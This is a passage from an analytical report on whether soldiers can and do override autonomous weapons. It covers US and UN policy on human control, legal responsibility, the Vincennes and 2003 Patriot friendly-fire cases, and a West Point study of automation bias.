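Under the directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or ask the operator whether to continue. Those limits include a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. In effect, a weapon that passes a limit comes under a consent rule, so it stops if the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the robot may fire only within a 200-metre sector, and the car swerves out of it. The robot must then stop or ask, even if it was operating under a veto rule a second earlier.

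But the directive does not require a human override for every weapon. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both "operator-supervised" weapons, which have a human on the loop, and weapons with a human out of the loop. Supervision does make approval easier. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The checkpoint robot's drone defence might qualify for this exemption, but a mode in which it picked out people to shoot would not.

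Another requirement comes close to a general off switch. According to a U.S. Department of Defense summary, weapons that use AI must be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles, adopted in 2020, is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This does not guarantee the soldier an override that works in time. Technicians at headquarters might be able to deactivate the robot within ten minutes, but that would not let the soldier prevent its next burst of fire.

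The 2023 version of this text was the first major update since the 2012 original, according to *NOTEWORTHY* by Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to replace the 2023 version. The deadline passed in early September, and on 26 September the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had still not released the new one, according to Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*.

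Other decisions that year pointed towards fewer restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. These decisions do not show what a new directive would require for operators.

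In a letter about the rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary might manipulate a weapon into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. A weapon manipulated this way may still be operating within all its limits. In that case, the clause on ending the engagement would not apply, and the last safeguard would be a person who notices the problem and can override the weapon.

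### What the Senate committee wants to add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further than the directive. It includes human supervision of autonomous weapons, a means to intervene in or end an engagement, and manual control as a fail-safe. It also provides for records of how systems select their targets and a repository of incidents.

The means to intervene would fill the directive's largest gap for a soldier who disagrees with a weapon that is working as designed. How much it would help depends on details such as timing. A manufacturer could cite the three-second veto in the checkpoint robot's attack mode as one, though the soldier could rarely use it in time.

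The repository resembles the database of unintended engagements that Deveraux proposes. A single override is weak evidence that the robot was at fault, since the soldier may have been wrong. But if soldiers at 30 checkpoints have stopped the same model of robot from firing on the same type of van, the target profile is probably at fault.

The provisions the committee approved will become law only if both houses pass the same text and the president signs it, and provisions often change or are dropped along the way. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the new Congress will have to start again.

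### Who answers for using or not using an override

According to the Pentagon's summary of its directive, everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon has a duty of care and must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. How this applies to a soldier depends on what the soldier did and knew.

| The soldier's action | What the car was | Likely legal position |
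|---|---|---|
| Lets the robot fire | Civilian | Possible war crime if the soldier knew and could have stopped it, or on some readings was reckless; otherwise perhaps a disciplinary matter |
| Stops the robot | Car bomb | No breach of the law of war; possibly a breach of orders |
| Fires after the robot has classified the car as civilian | Civilian | The same as for any soldier who fires on civilians, with the robot's warning as evidence |

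Doing nothing can be a crime. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I covers grave breaches that result from failing to act when there was a duty to do so. A soldier who recognises a family and chooses not to press the stop button under their hand is in a very different legal position from one who was dealing with a second car and never looked at the screen.

Under the law of war, a soldier can be punished for allowing an unlawful shot, but not for wrongly preventing a lawful one. A soldier who thinks only of prosecution under that law will stop the robot whenever there is doubt. Armies can counter this incentive through orders and discipline, and a soldier whose comrades died after an override may face an inquiry. But an order cannot remove the duty to call off an attack on people whom the soldier recognises as civilians.

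Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. A robot cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not fit a shot that no human subordinate chose. The commander is still responsible for his or her own decisions, such as placing the robot on a road full of civilian traffic or giving the soldier three seconds to object. If tests had shown that soldiers need five seconds, the commander could not easily blame the soldier for being late.

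These rules apply less directly to manufacturers. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) examined the UN experts' 2026 report on autonomous weapons and found few direct obligations on the companies that develop them. Horan and colleagues call for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. Such review would matter at the checkpoint if a software update changed how the robot scores vans and nobody told the soldier.

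The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. There may also have been no violation. If the commander tested the robot and chose the road carefully, and the soldier looked and saw nothing wrong, the deaths may legally count as a reasonable mistake. Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap. Reasonable mistakes also happen with rifles, but with a machine it is more likely that several people were each only slightly careless.

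### What states have agreed at the United Nations

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report with "elements" for a possible instrument.

The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group's chair stressed that the system's capabilities matter, not its designers' intentions. On that reading, a weapon stays in the category even if it has a stop button or soldiers are required to use it in a more restrictive mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that armed forces field some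 weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, although the weapons can operate fully autonomously. The checkpoint robot is similar, since only a switch separates its consent rule from its veto rule.

The wording is also loose about what counts as a single weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the group replaced "functionally integrated" components with components merely "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. It may then be impossible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon, and just as hard to decide who needs to be able to stop it.

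In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair's summary describes a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law, along with details of how people exercise them. An earlier draft listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and assurances that only a human could change its targets and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both provisions. It also wanted "human" to modify "control" as well as "judgment". On the evening of the adoption, Turkey's delegate still referred to "control and human judgment".

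Delegates changed much of the text in the last two days. The Washington Post, as Yu relays, reported that US and Russian diplomats deleted several provisions in the final 15 hours, including one that required human review before an attack on a target selected by AI. That provision would have come close to a consent rule for such targets. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the US State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not respond to questions. A week later, Austria publicly complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, which supports part of the report. The chair also removed a paragraph. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the adoption, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty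 language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

The remaining text can be interpreted narrowly. Turkey stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the machine may perform functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters a human has already authorised. Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the form that control takes.

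The next decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), but all decisions at the conference need consensus. Early on the last day, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", so states dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

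The experts will do this in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty outside the convention would not be subject to the veto, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

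### Judgment before activation or after it

Much of the argument over wording is about when a person must exercise judgment. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and Human Rights Watch wants people to be able to deactivate the weapon. Article 57 gives them a strong argument, because its duty to cancel an attack achieves little if nobody can cancel it. The facts can also change after activation, since a commander who sends the robot to an empty road at dawn may not know that a wedding party will use the road at noon.

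Deveraux places human judgment earlier, in decisions about the weapon's design, mission and deployment. There is also a practical case for this, since people can make those decisions with time, legal advice and test results, whereas a soldier facing a drone eight seconds away can add very little. A stop button that nobody could have pressed in time may serve mainly to shift blame onto the person beside it. Hepworth and colleagues' point about jamming also supports Deveraux's approach.

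Defenders of earlier judgment can also point to artillery shells, which are lawful even though gunners cannot recall them. The comparison works well for an interceptor missile but badly for a robot that guards a road for six hours. A shell usually lands within a minute or two on a place that people chose, while the robot chooses among vehicles that nobody had seen when the commander activated it.

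In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean that people supervise the weapon in real time or set limits on it beforehand. A British checkpoint robot might therefore have a supervisor with a stop button, while a missile-defence gun might have only preset limits. The policy sensibly allows for differences between weapons, but it doesn't give soldiers a general right to override them.

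*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), by the research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), sets out criteria for human control. They include understanding the system, predictability, monitoring with an opportunity to intervene, and effective means of intervention. Listing the last two separately is useful because a soldier may have a button and still be unable to stop the shot. The paper treats weapons that have lost their data link as a special case.

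For many weapons the two approaches are compatible. A commander could activate the checkpoint robot for 20 minutes at a time, on one stretch of road, with a soldier able to stop it throughout. Tight limits leave fewer errors for the soldier to catch, and the soldier can catch some that the limits don't prevent. The approaches conflict over a weapon that searches for targets for hours beyond radio contact. If judgment before launch is enough, such a weapon can be lawful with sufficiently narrow limits on targets, time and area. If someone must be able to intervene until it fires, armies could use it only where they can keep the radio link open despite jamming, if at all.

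## What happened when crews and automated weapons saw different things?

In the best-documented cases, people had the authority and the means to prevent the shot, but the weapon still hit the wrong aircraft. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes fired on an airliner in 1988, although the ship's computers showed it climbing steadily away from the airport. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile crews accepted their systems' false classifications of aircraft. Official inquiries into both cases published enough detail to compare what the machines displayed with what the crews believed.

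### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, combines radar returns and transponder replies into numbered tracks and guides missiles against them. Kahn and colleagues describe it as having correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as civilian. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports a weaker claim. In an endorsement attached to the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one. Aegis did track the aircraft climbing steadily and replying on Mode III, a transponder setting that airliners use but military aircraft can use too.

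On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The captain of the Vincennes ordered the crew to fire about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the airliner. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

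| Time before the firing order | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed | Who had authority to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | A new track 47 miles away, replying on Mode III | "Unknown, assumed enemy" | The captain, in self-defence |
| 3–4 minutes | 34 miles, 6,160 feet and climbing; Mode III only | An F-14 fighter, after an operator reported a military code | The captain |
| 2–3 minutes | 29 miles, 7,000 feet and climbing | An F-14, though one officer suggested an airliner | The captain; his superior agreed to a shot at 20 miles if he warned the aircraft first |
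| 1–2 minutes | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet and climbing | An F-14 that was ignoring warnings | The captain, who held fire |
| 20–30 seconds | About 15 miles, 11,000 feet and climbing | An F-14 descending towards the ship | The captain |

The first missile left the ship when the aircraft was 10 miles away, and the missiles struck it at 13,500 feet. All 290 people on board died.

The F-14 label probably came from a real signal that an operator attached to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor had a separate indicator that queried transponders only at a distance he set by hand. He selected the departing airliner but left the indicator set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It displayed a reply on Mode II, a military setting, with a code the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it,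 because atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. Aegis never attached the reply to the airliner's track. When another operator queried the track again, only Mode III came back. By then the F-14 report was circulating, and a crew member labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

Some of the crew looked for another explanation. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the published flight schedule, and the sailor found no such flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was late. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft was still labeled an F-14.

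The investigators found the reports of a descent hardest to explain. The tactical information coordinator, one of the operators who passed track data to the captain's team, called out a falling altitude while his own console should have shown a rising one. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to the event he expects. The investigators also considered the simpler possibility that he read out distances and his colleagues heard them as altitudes, or that he confused the two himself. Shortly before he reported the descent, the aircraft altitudes given in the ship's radio warnings had risen correctly from 4,000 to 10,000 feet.

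### How much the altitude mattered

The large screens in front of Captain Rogers could not show altitude in real time. To see it, he or his air-warfare adviser had to read a small display on a console. Rogers was occupied with the gunboats, a jammed gun and a sharp turn that threw books and equipment to the floor. The adviser had the altitude in front of him but passed on the spoken reports without checking them, and told the investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

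The crew acted against the Aegis output, but nobody appears to have compared its altitude reading with the spoken reports and decided that Aegis was wrong. The mistake began when they trusted a reading from another piece of equipment. Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew rejected the machine's output is therefore only partly right.

Rogers also asked his superior, the admiral commanding US forces in the area, who had no usable live data link and could not check the F-14 report. The admiral's agreement gave Rogers backing but no new information about the aircraft. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, had better information. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless because of its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of fighter radar signals and the pattern of earlier flights. Two of the Sides's operators recalled identifying it as a regular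 civilian flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing this. The declassified timeline, which has deletions, records no message passing these doubts to the Vincennes.

Senior officers disagreed about whether an accurate altitude report would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the wider region, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this report alone decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers would still have faced an unidentified contact that did not answer.

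The timeline offers some support for both Crowe and Crist. Rogers asked for permission to fire at 20 miles, while he was still receiving correct altitudes, so he saw a threat before the false report of a descent. But he held fire at that range because his sensors had detected no fighter radar, and he gave the order to fire within about half a minute of the first report that the aircraft was descending. The evidence seems to support little more than Fogarty's "might."

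### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes: semi-automatic, which follows a consent rule, and automatic, which follows a veto rule. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from an engineer that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more friendly aircraft. The Army initially advised units against using automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for operators to manage each engagement.

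In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried its transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and their rules let them fire in self-defence without asking anyone. They launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

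The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The summary does not give the operating mode, but it describes the launch as the crew's action.

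The classification was wrong for several reasons. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met those criteria when it started to descend. Its transponder also had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the airmen did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for another transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

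US Central Command, which ran the war, was more lenient. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes.

The next mistaken attack, on 24 March, was on a Patriot battery. According to a Central Command spokesman cited in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, but no Americans were hurt. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. It gives no source, and the official statements do not confirm this. If it is true, the battery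 was operating under a veto rule with nobody at the controls to object.

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They let batteries stay in automatic mode but required crews to keep their launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone switched a launcher to "ready". This safeguard failed near Karbala on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

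One of the two accounts of what happened is The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which relays Central Command's official summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The published account omits how many seconds remained.

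In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was searching for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

In both accounts, an officer gave an order before the launch, but the accounts differ on whether he meant it as an order to fire. Central Command's summary is official, but it doesn't explain why a jet looked like a missile. Hawley studied the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, but he published his version nearly 14 years later. If Hawley is right, the standby rule required the officer's consent before a launch, but the officer didn't realise that his order gave it. Hawley's account also makes the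 apparent agreement between the batteries weaker evidence, because readings caused by the same interference would not be independent.

### Two shootings in eleven engagements

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were friendly fire. The error rate is much smaller when measured against the number of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by individual aircraft), so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties.

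Both figures are correct, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Let *f* be the chance that a friendly sortie leads to a mistaken engagement, and assume that Patriot engages all nine real missiles. The share of engagements that are aimed at real missiles is then

9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*).

At the actual rate of two mistakes in 41,000 sorties, 82% of Patriot's engagements are correct. If *f* were one in 1,000, Patriot would engage about 41 friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, and only 18% of its engagements would be correct. Telling a crew that the system handles 99.9% of friendly aircraft correctly could therefore badly mislead them about the next alarm. A sensible crew would trust a missile warning more during a heavy Iraqi attack than on a night when hundreds of friendly aircraft were flying home.

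The panel concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. It also criticised the transponder system, which had performed badly in earlier exercises, and the poor sharing of data between air-defence units. It recommended more operator control over major actions, with changes to software, displays and training.

### "Undisciplined automation"

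Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory studied the shootings in response to his concerns. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without enough regard for the effect on human performance. Operators then have to handle whatever the software can't. Patriot's developers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

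Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment, and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley puts much of the blame on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, since the operators largely did what the Army had taught them.

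Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper and believed he had predicted the failure he was assessing. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training crews to trust Patriot, so that part of his diagnosis is hard to dismiss as hindsight. The board wanted operators to have more control, but Hawley was less hopeful and came to see reliable human supervision of a complex automated system as "an unreasonable performance expectation". In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he was no longer sure what adequate training would be.

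After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon to get approval, so the new rule largely took Patriot out of the war. This did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. By then the Army was also teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications, though training was not much longer than before. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

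### Why a rule about whom to trust would fail

A rule to follow the machine might have saved Flight 655 if it had made the crew act on Aegis's altitude and transponder data. The same rule would not have saved the Tornado, since the Patriot crew did follow the machine. A rule to follow the human would have saved neither aircraft, because Rogers believed he was facing a fighter and the Patriot crew believed they were facing a missile.

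Waiting helps only if better information arrives or somebody uses the time to check. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified it. On the Vincennes, Rogers held fire while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 11, and in that time he received false reports that it was descending. A glance at the altitude display could have exposed the error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such display to consult, because their own equipment had produced the error. They needed information from another unit, or a willingness to doubt the classification, which their training had discouraged.

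In a more recent shooting, a ship's systems failed to identify two friendly jets. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to an American aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, a network through which forces share tracks, had been down for about three hours that evening. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators cited the crew's false belief that Link 16 and the transponder system were working properly, and observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew could easily have taken "unknown" to mean an enemy, although it meant only that nobody had identified the aircraft.

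The inquiry judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. Janes reports that the Navy also blamed too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge the decision strongly enough. On the Vincennes, an officer did call out "possible COMAIR", but he had the captain's attention for only a few seconds.

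### Ukraine and the 2026 Iran war

There is much less public evidence from these wars. No official investigation comparable to those of the Vincennes and Patriot shootings appears to have been published on a dispute between an operator and a machine in either war.

In Ukraine, some attack drones can keep following the target their pilot selected even after jamming cuts the radio link. A pilot who notices a mistake at that point can no longer correct it. An operator could plausibly lose a disagreement this way, but there seem to be no public figures on how often it happens. There also seem to be no reliable figures on how often Ukrainian operators reject a target that software suggests, or how often they are right to do so.

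The evidence from the Iran war consists mainly of warnings. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The article links to an earlier report that connected the Pentagon's push for AI targeting with a deadly strike on an Iranian school. This does not establish that software selected the school, or that anyone doubted its output but lacked the time to check.

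The concern is still reasonable because software can produce so many targets that planners have little time to check each one. Planners often have hours to prepare a missile strike, unlike a Patriot crew with one minute, but a team with ten hours to approve 300 targets has only two minutes for each. The rules would still require the team's consent, but the team might have no time to look for evidence that a target was wrong.

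Human judgment can also fail. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that people must keep the decision to kill, but he accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by pointing out contradictions between the reports. His account supports having a second source of information at least as well as it supports leaving the decision to a person.

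### The disagreements that nobody investigated

Even a thorough investigation may be unable to establish what an operator saw. The Vincennes's tapes preserved the aircraft's track but not the console actions of the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, and the crew's memories were not a reliable substitute. Several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but the aircraft was then above 12,000. The investigators traced one such memory to a reading from 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as the wreckage fell. Without the tapes, the witnesses' agreement might have looked like strong evidence that the aircraft had dived.

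Selection bias is a bigger problem, because investigators reconstruct a disagreement in this detail when it ends in a death or a near miss, and seldom when a crew member doubts a classification, checks it and holds fire. The sound judgment of the Sides's captain was recorded only because another ship shot down the aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, but gives no count. Central Command did count some decisions not to fire in 2003. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they would land. No similar public count exists of friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified and crews chose not to shoot.

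The Vincennes investigation includes rare figures on encounters that ended without a shooting. In the month before the incident, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, only two of them to airliners. After one challenge, a British Airways flight turned as a US warship directed and came dangerously close to another airliner. The figures show that challenges were common and shootings rare, but they do not cover what the ships' systems displayed or whether anyone disagreed with them.

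Without such counts, nobody can calculate how often crews catch a machine's mistakes. Experimenters can calculate this in laboratory studies because they know every correct answer in advance. Based on the public record, Patriot crews in Iraq may have faced two false classifications and accepted both, or they may have faced 40 and rejected 38, which would mean they caught 95% of the errors.

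## What do people do when the machine contradicts or resists them?

In a laboratory, experimenters decide when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how often people go along with it. The counts differ widely. In one experiment, military cadets switched to a wrong answer on a machine's advice in about 4% of rounds. In another, people changed their minds in most cases where a robot contradicted them, although the robot was answering at random. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted, and much of the rest probably depends on how easily people could check the answer themselves.

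### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

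Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy, using a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. Ten real rounds followed, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. After participants answered, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

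The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the question, and only those with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

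On these figures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, and both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, though the first finding is more reliable than the second.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The number of rounds shows that the denominator for the 3.9% and 9.0% rates includes nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. (With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, one would expect about 524 rounds.) Including rounds with right advice makes these rates understate how often people gave in to wrong advice when they received it. In a separate model limited to rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated the probability of giving in at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

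Even in those rounds, participants had sometimes already made the same mistake as the AI, so they had no answer to switch. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, cadets gave in to wrong advice in about 10% of the rounds where they actually disagreed with the AI, and civilians in about a third. These are rough estimates, because people probably did worse under time pressure.

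The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, which is that the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice. For all 229 "rejections" to be real, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in almost 90% of those rounds, but they were right 77% of the time. Most of the 229 were therefore probably rounds in which the cadet was already right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer.

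Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But their counts do not support their conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The nearly equal rates are also weak evidence on whether West Point cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as civilians. Both rates are close to 50%, which is expected when half the advice is correct and few people switch.

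### Why the cadets did better

The experimenters also varied how they described the source of the advice. In some rounds, participants read that the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training" on the task, and in others that it was "still undergoing testing". Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds after advice from a tested source and in 4.6% after advice from an untested one. It made almost no difference to them whether the source was an AI or a human. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate whatever the description, 11.7% against 11.4%. (A summary table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the ratios are safer to rely on than the levels.)

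Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In most real situations it would be, because a tested system should be better than an untested one. But in the experiment the "tested" source was wrong as often as the other, so cadets gained nothing by believing the description.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In the untimed practice rounds, the civilians were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and people who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the gap remains in the model that produced the 8.3% and 18.2%, which adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. In that model, a person's background in AI had no detectable effect, which weakens the suggestion that the cadets' AI education protected them.

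Other explanations are possible. The cadets chose to attend West Point, and people who choose a military career may differ from other students to begin with. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when far more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed, but attitudes to AI may have. The cadets were more worried about the dangers of AI than the civilians and less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

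The cadets were students working for course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment also tested only how people respond to advice, not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An example at the checkpoint would be a soldier who waves a car bomb through because the robot did not flag it.

### A little knowledge

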